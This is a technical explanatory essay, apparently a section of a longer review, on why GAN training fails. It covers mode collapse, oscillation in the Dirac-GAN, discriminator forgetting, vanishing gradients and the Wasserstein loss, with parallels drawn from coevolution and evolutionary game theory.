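The paired loss, also called relativistic, matches each real sample with a generated one and depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two. With the standard loss, the discriminator can put all generated points on one side of a single boundary, and the generator can respond by moving them all just across it, near the same data point. The paired loss instead compares each generated point with its own real sample. In the table, the point moving to B is paired with B, and the loss stays constant until the point arrives. Sun and colleagues proved that,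 under this loss, every starting position has a path to full coverage along which the loss never rises.

The proof shows that a path to B exists that never rises, but not that gradient steps will find it. On the level stretch, nothing pulls the travelling point towards B. The theory also assumes that the discriminator can always single out an isolated fake, however close it is to real data. Real discriminators are smoother, which should weaken the barrier. Sun and colleagues expect wide networks, long training, careful tuning and a lucky starting point to hide the effect.

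Collapse did occur in a small experiment with data in two clusters, at 0 and 4. The standard GAN stayed for a while in a state where all the generated points were near 0 and the discriminator's loss was close to the predicted 0.48. The discriminator gave points at 0 a score of about ⅓ and points at 4 a score of about 1, which are the theoretical values when the generator produces only one of two modes. The GAN with the paired loss also collapsed, but it left that state after 800 iterations, about three times faster than the standard GAN.

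The paired loss had an uneven advantage on real images. On CIFAR-10, it improved FID from 49 to 34 (lower is better), but the gap shrank to about one point with spectral normalization, a common technique that limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. On STL-10, the paired loss did slightly worse without spectral normalization and about equally well with it. FID also mixes image quality with diversity, so we can't tell from these scores how much of any gain came from recovered modes. Tests on unbalanced data, using both two clusters and handwritten digits, give better evidence. The standard GAN collapsed in these tests, while the paired version roughly reproduced the proportions of the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) adopts the paired loss specifically to counter mode dropping.

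Unrolling approximates a perfectly adapted discriminator, so in theory it can't remove these minima, which exist even against such a discriminator. Lag and bad minima are therefore separate causes of collapse, and they look different in training. A generator that adapts faster than its discriminator moves from mode to mode, partly because of the rotation of gradient dynamics, while a generator in a bad minimum stays where it is.

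*Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* describes another way a generator can lose modes, which applies when its images are still easy to recognise as fake. A good discriminator then scores nearly all real images close to 1 and nearly all fakes close to 0. A missing mode therefore scores no higher than one the generator already imitates, unlike in the two-mode game, where the missing mode had the higher score. The generator is not penalised for leaving the mode out, and it is more likely to move toward large modes.

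### From fitting to collapse

Collapse can also follow a period of successful training. In *Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training*, Gao and Li (2025) divide training into a fitting phase, in which samples approach the data, and a later collapse phase. They link collapse to mode mixture, in which a generator produces samples that lie between modes, such as a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7. They measure mixture using the generator's "steepness", or how much its output changes when its random input changes slightly. Because a generator is a continuous function, one that produces both 1s and 7s must also produce shapes in between, and the steeper it is there, the fewer inputs produce these blends.

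Gao and Li combine steepness with the discriminator's gradient to detect when training shifts from fitting the data to collapse, and they stop training at that point. They report that this preserved quality and diversity on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. The large image GAN of 2018 had no such signal. Its weights grew throughout training, and there was no consistent threshold at which it collapsed. Early stopping avoids collapse without removing its cause, and it helps only if the generator has covered the data before training stops.

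Nobody has fully explained that cause. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) calls it a mystery how collapse occurs in practice. It gives two toy examples in which a generator that can only stretch or shrink a range of numbers ends up shrinking it to a point. In one, a kink in the discriminator causes the collapse. In the other, the cause is numerical error that builds up because training steps have a finite size. *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Barsha and Eberle, 2025) still treats the problem as open.

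### Selection and shared weights

The two-mode game resembles focusing, since the generator specialises in whatever the current discriminator scores too generously for its own good. But evolution would play the same game differently. Treat each sample as an individual, start with 90% A, use the optimal discriminator's scores as fitness, and let individuals reproduce in proportion to it. The share of A falls to 79%, then 68%, then 59%, and approaches one half. Under Hillis's harsher rule, where the worse half leaves no offspring, the share would end up swinging between 20% and 80%. Neither rule eliminates a mode here, because selection changes how common the existing individuals are and leaves the survivors as they were. (Populations do lose variants in other ways, through chance or when a variant stays at a disadvantage for too long.)

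A generator has no survivors that stay as they were, because all its samples share the same weights. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested how much this matters. They replaced the generator with 2,000 points in the plane and trained a real discriminator to tell them from the ring of eight clusters. They could then choose how strongly the points influenced each other. Point $a$ at position $X_a$ moves with velocity

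$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\Bigl[(g_1 - g_2)\,\nabla D(X_a) + g_2 \sum_b \nabla D(X_b)\Bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of points, $\nabla D$ the slope of the discriminator's score, $g_1$ the weight of a point's own slope, and $g_2$ the weight of every other point's slope. The sum is the same for all points, so it pushes the whole cloud in one direction.

With $g_2 = 0$, each point climbed its own slope, and the cloud split up and soon covered all eight clusters. With $g_2$ at one fifth of $g_1$, the points stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely. This small ratio was enough because, with 2,000 points, the average slope of the cloud has 500 times the weight of a point's own slope.

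Both runs used the same data, starting positions and kind of discriminator, so an opponent that rewards specialisation was not enough to cause collapse. But coupling also makes the cloud as a whole move faster at a given learning rate, and Durr and colleagues found that the onset of collapse also depends on how much training each side gets relative to the other. Their model assumes that all points influence one another equally and that this influence never changes, which holds only approximately even for extremely wide networks. An ordinary generator can learn to treat different inputs more independently.

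If shared weights are a large part of the problem, mode collapse differs from focusing in how it can be undone. A population that has lost an ability has to rediscover it through mutation, and keeping a variety of individuals guards against the loss. A collapsed generator can often return to an abandoned mode as soon as the discriminator's scores change, as the generators on the ring did repeatedly. But it fails to hold several modes at once. Keeping a variety of generators doesn't directly help with that, whereas the paired loss and unrolling act on the signal that moves a single generator's samples.

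## Why the two networks can circle without settling

On the ring of eight clusters, the generator without unrolling kept moving from one cluster to the next. A GAN can circle like this even when the data have only one mode, which leaves no others to drop. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proved this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with an example small enough to work through by hand.

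### The smallest GAN

In this example, the Dirac-GAN, all the real data lie at position 0 on a line. The generator has one parameter, $x$, the position of every sample it produces. The discriminator has one parameter, $y$, and gives a point at position $s$ the score $ys$, so $y$ is the slope of its score. A high score here means "fake", the reverse of the usual convention. With a linear loss, the objective is the score of the generator's sample, $xy$. The generator changes $x$ to lower this score, and the discriminator changes $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where the samples match the data and the discriminator scores every point 0.

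The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the direction of $x$, and $x$ in the direction of $y$. If both sides take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment, the update is

$$x \leftarrow x - hy, \qquad y \leftarrow y + hx$$

Suppose the game starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$. The fake lies to the right of the data, so the discriminator tilts upward on that side, and the slope pushes the fake left. The slope is steepest when the fake reaches the data, so it pushes the fake past the data to the other side. The slope doesn't shrink at that moment because the discriminator's gradient is $x$, which is zero. The discriminator then tilts the other way, and the same motion repeats in mirror image.

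Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + h^2$. With $h = 0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step. It reaches 1.64 times its initial value after 100 steps and about 145 times after 1,000.

A smaller step slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. With $h = 0.01$, the networks need 1,000 steps to go as far round as they would in 100 of the larger steps, and their distance from the solution grows by 5% instead of 64%. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps lead away from the solution at every step size. With infinitely small steps, the pair would move in a perfect circle.

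GAN training usually alternates, so the discriminator responds to the generator's new position. With alternating steps, $x^2 + y^2 - hxy$ never changes. From the same starting point, with $h = 0.1$, the distance stays between 0.98 and 1.03. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the difference by comparing the circular motion to that of a pendulum or a planet, which conserves energy. A simultaneous step follows the circle's tangent, so it always lands outside the circle. Alternating steps amount to the leapfrog method, a way of simulating such systems that approximately preserves their energy.

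### Eigenvalues, and what a penalty changes

Every update above multiplies the pair $(x, y)$ by the same 2×2 matrix, and the eigenvalues of that matrix determine what happens in the long run. For simultaneous steps the matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -h \\ h & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 1 \pm hi$$

The imaginary part makes each multiplication turn the pair around the solution. The eigenvalue's magnitude, here $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$, is the average stretch per step. The pair spirals outward if the magnitude is above 1 and inward if it is below 1. With alternating steps, the magnitude is exactly 1 for any step size below 2. As long as the steps are small, extra discriminator updates keep it at 1 and only make the pair rotate faster.

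The system converges only if the size of the eigenvalues falls below 1. Suppose we add a penalty of $y^2/2$ on the discriminator's slope. The discriminator's update becomes $y \leftarrow y + h(x - y)$, which shrinks the slope even when the fake is exactly on the data. The bottom-right entry of the matrix falls from 1 to 0.9, and the eigenvalues become $0.95 \pm 0.087i$, with size $\sqrt{0.91}$, or 0.954.

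The table compares four kinds of update with $h = 0.1$, all starting at a distance of 1. In an extragradient step, each side makes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from where it started.

| Update | Size of the eigenvalues | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 0.61 |
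| Simultaneous, with penalty | 0.954 | 0.008 |

The step size matters once there is a penalty. With a penalty of $\gamma y^2/2$ and simultaneous steps, the squared size is $1 - \gamma h + h^2$, so training converges only if $h$ is less than $\gamma$. With a weak penalty of $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, it diverges at a step size of 0.1 but converges at 0.04. The rotation disappears at $\gamma = 2$. A very strong penalty slows convergence because the discriminator stays almost flat and gives the generator little gradient.

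In a real GAN, the penalty applies to the slope of the discriminator's score at the real images. Mescheder and colleagues proved that GANs with this penalty converge if the generator can reproduce the data exactly and training starts close enough to a solution. An earlier proof, by Nagarajan and Kolter, had shown that GANs converge locally without any penalty, but it assumed that the data spread over the whole space. Images probably lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. If the discriminator's score slopes in a direction that leads off the sheet, the real images do not correct that slope during training, just as the data do not correct the slope $y$ in the Dirac-GAN.

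The experiments support the penalty, although they don't show that rotation was the problem it solved. On images from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, training without the penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with it was stable. On small two-dimensional problems, the penalty improved the results only slightly. The Dirac-GAN is also an imperfect guide to practice, because WGAN-GP, a popular variant that pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN but has worked well on images.

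### Cycles that contain no solution

Much of the appeal of extragradient steps and similar methods is that they spiral inwards in games like $xy$. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) showed that a slight change to the game can stop them from doing so.

A large family of training methods uses noisy gradients and gradually shrinking steps, including methods with simultaneous, alternating or extragradient steps and methods that update the discriminator several times per generator update. In the long run, these methods follow the path that infinitely small steps would take. If that path leads into an attracting cycle, so do the methods, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided that they start near the cycle with small enough steps. The cycle need not contain a point where both gradients are zero.

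Their simplest example adds a small term to the game:

$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^4}{4}\right)$$

The extra term rewards the discriminator for having a slope when the slope is small and penalises it when the slope is large. The pair therefore drifts outwards near the solution and inwards far from it, and the two effects balance near a circle of radius 1.15. Extragradient steps end up on this cycle even with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Adam, the optimiser that most GANs use, also failed in further tests. In another example the solution is stable, but it is surrounded by a cycle that repels nearby paths, so training that starts outside the cycle rarely reaches the solution.

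These results do not rule out penalties. In the first example, a penalty of $\gamma y^2/2$ with $\gamma$ larger than $\varepsilon$ would cancel the reward that keeps the cycle going. But that is easy to see only because the game has two parameters and a known formula. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in real GANs, and they do not claim that cycles are the main reason GAN training fails. They did prove that a method can settle into a stable pattern without finding a solution.

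### Rock, paper, scissors

Replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, circles in much the same way. The share $p_i$ of a population that plays strategy $i$ grows in proportion to how much better than average the strategy does:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}p_i}{\mathrm{d}t} = p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

Here $u_i$ is the average payoff of strategy $i$ against the current population, and $\bar u$ is the population's average payoff. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. If half the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors lose 0.25. Paper therefore becomes more common and scissors less common. Once paper is common, scissors do well, and then rock does.

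Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, describe this motion as one in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the equal mix of strategies and the current population never changes. Equivalently, the product of the three shares is constant. In the example, the product stays at 1/32, while the equal mix would give 1/27. The population repeatedly returns to its starting point and gets no closer to the equal mix.

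The resemblance to the $xy$ game is mathematical. According to Bailey and colleagues, replicator dynamics and gradient descent with infinitely small steps belong to one family of learning rules, all of which circle the equilibrium at a constant distance in zero-sum games like these, although the measure of distance differs between rules. Both also spiral outwards when discrete simultaneous updates replace the infinitely small steps. In the evolutionary case, the population then swings towards states in which almost everyone uses a single strategy, and a finite population would eventually lose a strategy by chance. Cycling and oscillation are therefore a closer match than their descriptions alone suggested. However, the mathematical link covers only selection among a fixed list of strategies, and the populations in the numbers game also produced new strategies by mutation.

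In rock, paper, scissors, each strategy beats one other and loses to one, so a population cannot become better in any absolute sense, only harder to exploit. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 points per game against the population above and zero against the equal mix. The population makes no lasting progress by this standard, but its average over time does. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that the time average of replicator dynamics converges to the equilibrium in a wide class of games, including some whose payoffs also evolve.

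Selection also makes progress when some strategies are bad. Boone and Piliouras proved that strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. For example, if a fourth strategy lost to rock, paper and scissors, it would disappear, and the other three would go on circling.

A GAN's progress is measured against the data, and in the $xy$ game the generator's distance from the data is $|x|$. As the pair circles, the generator matches the data exactly twice per lap, so training could stop there if one knew when. The objective's value isn't enough to identify those moments, because it is zero both when the generator matches the data ($x = 0$) and when the discriminator is flat ($y = 0$), which is when the generator is farthest from the data.

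Averaging over time helps in the $xy$ game too, since the average position of the fakes over a lap is close to 0. Convergence results for such games therefore often concern the average. For example, the algorithm in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) returns the mean of all the parameter values it has visited. With a GAN, one could either mix past generators or average the weights, but neither is sure to work. A mixture of past generators would put fakes on both sides of the data. Averaging the weights works in the $xy$ game because the objective is linear in each parameter, which is not true of neural networks. In one of Hsieh and colleagues' examples, the running average converged to a point that was not a solution.

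### A discriminator that forgets

The discriminator in the Dirac-GAN has only one slope, so it can't reject fakes on both sides of the data at once. A discriminator with many weights could, but ordinary training does little to make it do so. Each batch of fakes comes from the current generator, and neural networks tend to forget what they learned from earlier data when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this lets a collapsed generator cycle through the same modes. The discriminator learns to reject fakes at one mode, the generator moves to another, and by the time it returns, the discriminator accepts the old fakes again.

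Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed this on the ring of eight clusters. The discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified the fakes from iteration 3,000 as real. Its score depended mostly on how far a point lay from the current fakes, whether or not real data were nearby. A generator that follows this score moves away from its current fakes, but not necessarily towards the real data.

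Liang and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure how much a discriminator forgets about earlier fakes. They saved a large set of fakes at regular intervals during GAN training, then trained a fresh discriminator on the sets one after another, without showing it the earlier sets again. After training on each new set, it recognised far fewer fakes from the previous set than before. This test probably exaggerates the forgetting, because the discriminator trained to convergence on each set, whereas in a GAN it makes small updates while the fakes change gradually.

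### Adding discriminators to keep old knowledge

If one discriminator forgets something, another could retain it. *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (Mangalam and Garg, 2021) builds a method on this idea. The method starts with an ordinary GAN and a few stored real examples, at most one per mode.

1. After a warm-up period, every discriminator scores the stored examples, with a high score meaning "real". If the highest score for an example exceeds the average over the discriminators by more than a set factor, the method adds a new discriminator with random weights. An unusually high score suggests that the generator makes few or poor samples of that mode.
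2. Each fake usually goes to the discriminator that gives it the lowest score and occasionally to a random one. Only that discriminator trains on it, so each one tends to specialise in fakes from particular modes. Real samples go to discriminators at random.
3. The generator trains against a weighted average of all the scores, in which the lowest score has the largest weight.
4. After another warm-up period, the check is repeated with a higher threshold.

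As printed, the rule for adding discriminators never allows a second one to be added when the first one's score is positive, because with a single discriminator the highest score is also the average.

Mangalam and Garg tested the link between forgetting and collapse on the stacked digits with 1,000 combinations. At each epoch, they trained a small classifier on the discriminator's internal features to identify the combination in a real image. With a single discriminator, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to the level reached using a discriminator with random weights, and then the generator collapsed completely. With added discriminators, the accuracy rose and stayed up, and the generator kept nearly all the modes. This order fits the idea that forgetting causes collapse. But collapse can also cause forgetting, because the discriminator can easily recognise fakes from a few modes without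 keeping detailed features. The test also measures only how well the discriminator's features distinguish real images from one another, not whether it still rejects old fakes.

| GAN on stacked digits | Modes seen, out of 1,000 | Divergence | Equivalent number of equally common modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN | 850 | 0.73 | 482 |
| DCGAN with added discriminators | 1,000 | 0.078 | 925 |
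| D2GAN, with two discriminators throughout | 1,000 | 0.080 | 923 |

The improvement over the plain DCGAN is large, but D2GAN does equally well with a fixed pair of discriminators and no check for forgetting. The published comparison with unrolling is not a fair test, because its figure for unrolling matches Metz and colleagues' result for a deliberately small discriminator. On synthetic datasets of increasing difficulty, the new method, D2GAN and unrolling all kept their modes through the fourth level and lost them at the fifth.

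On CIFAR-10, the method lowered FID for every GAN that Mangalam and Garg tried. FID fell from 8.94 to 6.11 for BigGAN, a large image GAN from 2018, but only from 14.21 to 13.8 for a GAN with spectral normalization. The BigGAN result depended on the settings, and FID was worse than for BigGAN alone with more than seven discriminators (14.23) or when discriminators were added too late (9.37). If the benefit came purely from remembering more, extra discriminators should not do this much damage, although Mangalam and Garg say that too many leave training incomplete.

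### Telling the two causes apart

Rotation occurs because both networks respond to each other's current state, while forgetting comes from what the discriminator loses between visits to the same mode. In the $xy$ game, old samples do not stop the rotation by themselves. Simultaneous training is equivalent to alternating training in which the discriminator receives the previous fake instead of the current one, and this one-step delay turns a bounded orbit into an outward spiral. With an equal mixture of the current and previous fakes, the orbit still spirals outwards, at about half the rate.

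Thanh-Tung and Tran gave the Dirac-GAN a discriminator with a small hidden layer, which can form a peak at the real data and reject fakes on both sides. When they trained it only on the current fake, it became a slope again, and the two networks oscillated. They proved that a slope is the best this discriminator can do with one fake. When they added a single old fake from the other side of the data, the discriminator formed a peak and the generator settled close to the data. Training on old fakes can therefore stop the circling, but only if the discriminator can make use of them.

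A smaller step does not bring old fakes back into the training batch, but a penalty on the discriminator's slope can make them less necessary. A discriminator whose score peaks at every real image rejects fakes in any direction around those images, so what it learned from earlier fakes remains useful for later ones. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments on digits, a discriminator with this penalty kept scoring old fakes below ½ throughout training, while an ordinary discriminator's scores for them changed unpredictably.

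Liang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two remedies. They trained GANs on the ring of eight clusters, with ten runs for each method, and measured a version of the inception score, which is higher when samples are both recognisable and varied. Real data score about 7.87.

| Addition to the discriminator's training | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 2.33 |
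| Pull all weights towards zero | 5.97 | 1.67 |
| Pull all weights towards their past average | 7.31 | 0.16 |
| Pull the weights that mattered for earlier fakes towards their past values | 7.67 | 0.11 |

The last method is elastic weight consolidation, which estimates from squared gradients how much each weight mattered and holds the important ones in place more firmly. The pull towards zero contains no information about earlier fakes and corresponds to the $y^2/2$ penalty in the $xy$ game. This pull accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last.

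The remaining third may have a cause other than memory. Pulling the discriminator towards its past weights also damps its movements, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be seen as slowing the discriminator down weight by weight. They also report three settings for elastic weight consolidation but only one for the pull towards zero, which might do better at another strength. Isolating the effect of memory requires changing only which fakes the discriminator sees. Thanh-Tung and Tran did this in their experiment with the single old fake, but their data consisted of one point.

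## How the discriminator stops giving a useful signal

A discriminator that forgets old fakes still gives the generator a gradient, though that gradient sometimes points in the wrong direction. The gradient disappears when the discriminator separates real from generated samples so well that its score is flat around every fake, or when it gets stuck and cannot separate them at all.

### When the discriminator wins

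Replacing the original generator loss with $-\log D$ changes one factor in the generator's gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the discriminator's logit $a$ (its output before the final sigmoid).

$$\left|\frac{\partial \log(1-D)}{\partial a}\right| = D, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial (-\log D)}{\partial a}\right| = 1 - D$$

If a fake scores 0.001, this factor is 0.001 with the original loss and 0.999 with the substitute, which is why people call the substitute the non-saturating loss.

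The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* traces the problem to the game being zero-sum. The discriminator has a classifier's usual loss, which flattens only once its classifications are right. The generator in the original game minimises the negative of that loss, so its own loss flattens when it is losing. The non-saturating loss gives each network a strong gradient while it is losing, but makes the game no longer zero-sum, and the tutorial gives no theoretical reason for the change.

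This repair works only up to a point. Suppose all the real data lie at position 0 on a line, all the fakes lie at position 1, and the discriminator's logit at position $s$ is $k(\tfrac12 - s)$, where $k$ is how steeply the logit falls from the data to the fakes. While the fakes stay there, a larger $k$ always improves the discriminator's objective, so $k$ keeps growing. The last two columns give the slope of the generator's loss with respect to the position of the fakes.

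| Steepness $k$ | Score of the fakes | Slope, original loss | Slope, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 | 20 |

As the discriminator improves, one gradient vanishes and the other keeps growing.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed both effects on images. They trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew quickly and became noisier, and generator updates based on it made the images worse.

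In one dimension, the growing gradient at least points towards the data. With thousands of pixel values, its direction is much less certain. The non-saturating gradient is the slope of the score divided by the score, so a score near zero magnifies any error in the slope. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the errors in the score and its slope as independent random noise, and proved that the gradient then has infinite variance and no preferred direction. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption. The noise would also make the score negative half the time, which is impossible for a probability, so the theorem illustrates the instability but doesn't show how large it is.

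Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) also showed that, when the discriminator is optimal and the two distributions overlap, the non-saturating loss minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the generator to the data, minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They argue that this function penalises missing modes very little, which would explain why GANs drop them. The two-mode game partly supports this. The penalty for leaving out half of the data is 0.26 with the non-saturating loss and 0.43 with the original one. But for a generator that produces only one of ten equally common modes, the penalty is 1.25 with the non-saturating loss and 1.05 with the original, so the non-saturating loss is not more lenient when collapse is severe.

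### Why a perfect discriminator usually exists

In the line example, the data and the fakes share no points. Arjovsky and Bottou argue that the same is nearly always true of real GANs because of the number of dimensions involved.

1. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colours, which has 12,288 values. However it bends and stretches its inputs, its images fill at most a 100-dimensional sheet in that space. Real images probably lie on a thin sheet too.
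2. Two such sheets may cross, but they almost never coincide over a stretch. Two curves drawn on paper behave the same way: they usually meet at isolated points, and a tiny random shift separates any stretch where they ran together.
3. The crossings contain practically none of the real or generated images. A discriminator can therefore score almost every real image 1 and almost every fake 0, with flat ground around each of them.
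4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then log 2, its maximum, no matter how close the sheets lie. A generator whose images are almost right gets the same value as one that produces noise.

A real discriminator only approaches this ideal. If its scores and slopes differ from the ideal ones by less than $\varepsilon$, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's samples respond to changes in its weights. The gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches the ideal.

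Experiments with frozen generators support the argument. Even after a generator had trained for 25 epochs and its images looked remarkably good, a new discriminator learned to tell them from real ones with 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Ordinary training usually updates the discriminator only once per generator update, so the discriminator rarely gets that far, and the theory describes what happens if it does.

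As one remedy, Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding random noise to every image before the discriminator scores it. The noise spreads both distributions over the whole space, so they overlap and no discriminator can be perfect. On the line, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits the optimal steepness $k$ to $1/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $k$ is 4 and a fake at position 1 scores 0.12, which leaves a usable slope under either loss.

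### The Wasserstein loss

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose the real data lie evenly along a vertical line segment and the fakes along an identical segment at a distance $\theta$ to one side. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every $\theta$ except 0, where it drops to zero. The Wasserstein distance is $\theta$, so it shrinks steadily as the fakes approach the real data.

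Nobody can compute the cheapest way of moving the probability for distributions of images, but the distance also equals

$$W = \max_{f} \; \Bigl[ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{real } x} f(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{random } z} f(G(z)) \Bigr]$$

where the maximum runs over all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning functions whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. A network called the critic takes the discriminator's place and learns $f$. Its output can be any number, not just a probability.

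The Lipschitz condition keeps the critic's slope from vanishing. Without it, the critic could increase the difference between its outputs on data and fakes without limit by scaling them up, and it could change sharply somewhere between the data and the fakes while staying flat on either side. With the condition, if the data are at 0 and the fakes are at 1, the critic can only reach the largest difference by keeping a constant slope of 1 between them. More training brings the critic closer to that slope and so improves the generator's gradient, whereas more training of an ordinary discriminator destroys it.

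The method updates the critic five times for each generator update. After each critic update, it clips every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which limits how steep the critic can become. Arjovsky and colleagues call clipping a "clearly terrible" way to enforce this limit, because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish again in a deep network. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) adds that clipping lets the critic represent only some of the functions with a given maximum slope.

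A practical benefit of the Wasserstein GAN is that its critic's loss estimates the distance between the generated samples and the data, up to a constant factor that depends on the network. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained on photographs of bedrooms, this loss fell as the images improved. Ordinary GAN losses, like fitness curves in coevolution, are a poor guide to progress.

"Wasserstein GAN" also claims that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse is the best response to a *fixed* critic. This claim is too strong. In the earlier example, two generated points sit on A while the data are at A and B, one unit apart. If only one point moves to B, the Wasserstein distance falls steadily from 0.5 to 0, so the barrier that Sun and colleagues found under the standard loss is gone. But if both points move together, the distance stays at 0.5. A generator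 whose shared weights make its samples move together could therefore remain collapsed.

### The same loss of signal in coevolution

The coevolutionary counterpart is disengagement. In the contest between bit strings, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge biased mutation towards 75 ones in the parasites and 25 in the hosts. Soon every parasite beat every host, so selection could no longer favour any individual over another within either population, and the populations drifted too far apart for their counts of ones to overlap again by chance.

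Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) point out in *Caring versus Sharing* that drift is especially damaging to good solutions. In a 100-bit string with 95 ones, resetting a random bit to 0 or 1 with equal chance is 19 times as likely to remove a one as to add one.

Disengagement closely resembles vanishing gradients because the signal fades on both sides. On the line, the slope of the discriminator's objective with respect to $k$ equals the score of the fakes, so the discriminator stops learning along with the generator as that score approaches zero. However, a disengaged population keeps mutating and gets worse, while a generator with almost no gradient stays roughly where it is. Training with the non-saturating loss against a nearly perfect discriminator looks more like drift, since the generator takes large steps in unreliable directions and its images deteriorate.

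The match fails when it comes to repair. Changing the loss can restore a generator's gradient, but no fitness formula can break the ties in a population that loses every win-or-lose contest. (Reinforcement learning from comparisons within a group of responses loses its signal in the same way if all the responses earn identical rewards.)

But this difference lies in what the contest measures, and evolution can also use more detailed measurements. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, remove any individual that has suffered a set number of defeats. Applying this rule directly to two opposed populations led to severe disengagement. For tasks with continuous scores, they eliminated the problem by deciding victories and defeats between members of the same population. In the numbers game, a 50 and a 55 both lose to a 65, but the 55 loses by less, and selection can favour it if the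 result includes the margin. The Wasserstein loss makes a similar change by measuring how far the fakes are from the data rather than whether they can be distinguished from it.

### When the discriminator gets stuck

The opposite failure comes from Li, Madry and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, who call it discriminator collapse. Their real data are an equal mixture of two bell curves on a line, each with standard deviation 1. The generator produces a mixture of the same form and adjusts only the two means. The discriminator consists of two intervals, and it scores every point inside them 1 and every point outside them 0. The objective is

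$$L = 1 + (\text{share of real data inside}) - (\text{share of fakes inside})$$

On an equal mix of real and generated points, the discriminator's accuracy is $L/2$. The best discriminator covers the regions where real points are denser than generated ones. The two densities cross at most three times, so two intervals are enough to cover these regions.

Gradient steps move each end of an interval outwards if real data are denser than fakes there, and inwards if fakes are denser. An interval where fakes are denser throughout therefore shrinks from both ends until its width is zero.

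In their example, the real means are −2 and 2, the generator's means are −1 and 2.5, and one of the discriminator's intervals runs from −1 to 0.2. The best discriminator would label as real everything to the left of about −1.5 and the stretch from about 0.7 to 2.2. The interval starts only half a unit from the left region, but fakes are denser than real samples at both of its ends, so its left end moves right, away from that region, and its right end moves left. On its own, this interval gives an accuracy of 45%. Each step of shrinking it improves the accuracy, but the process ends with the interval closed and the accuracy at 50%, while the best discriminator reaches 62%.

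Li and colleagues write that a closed interval can never reopen, but their update rule implies this only while fakes remain denser than real data at that point. Once both intervals have closed where there are too many fakes, the generator gets no gradient, so the fakes stay where they are and neither interval can reopen.

To find out how common such failures are, they set the real means to −0.5 and 0.5 and started the generator from a grid of positions between −1 and 1, with 120 random discriminators for each position. A generator trained against an optimal discriminator at every step always found the data, unless its two means started in the same place. Ordinary gradient steps often failed. Unrolling the discriminator for five steps helped, but many runs still failed. Replacing the difference in the objective with its absolute value raised the success rate but did not prevent the collapse.

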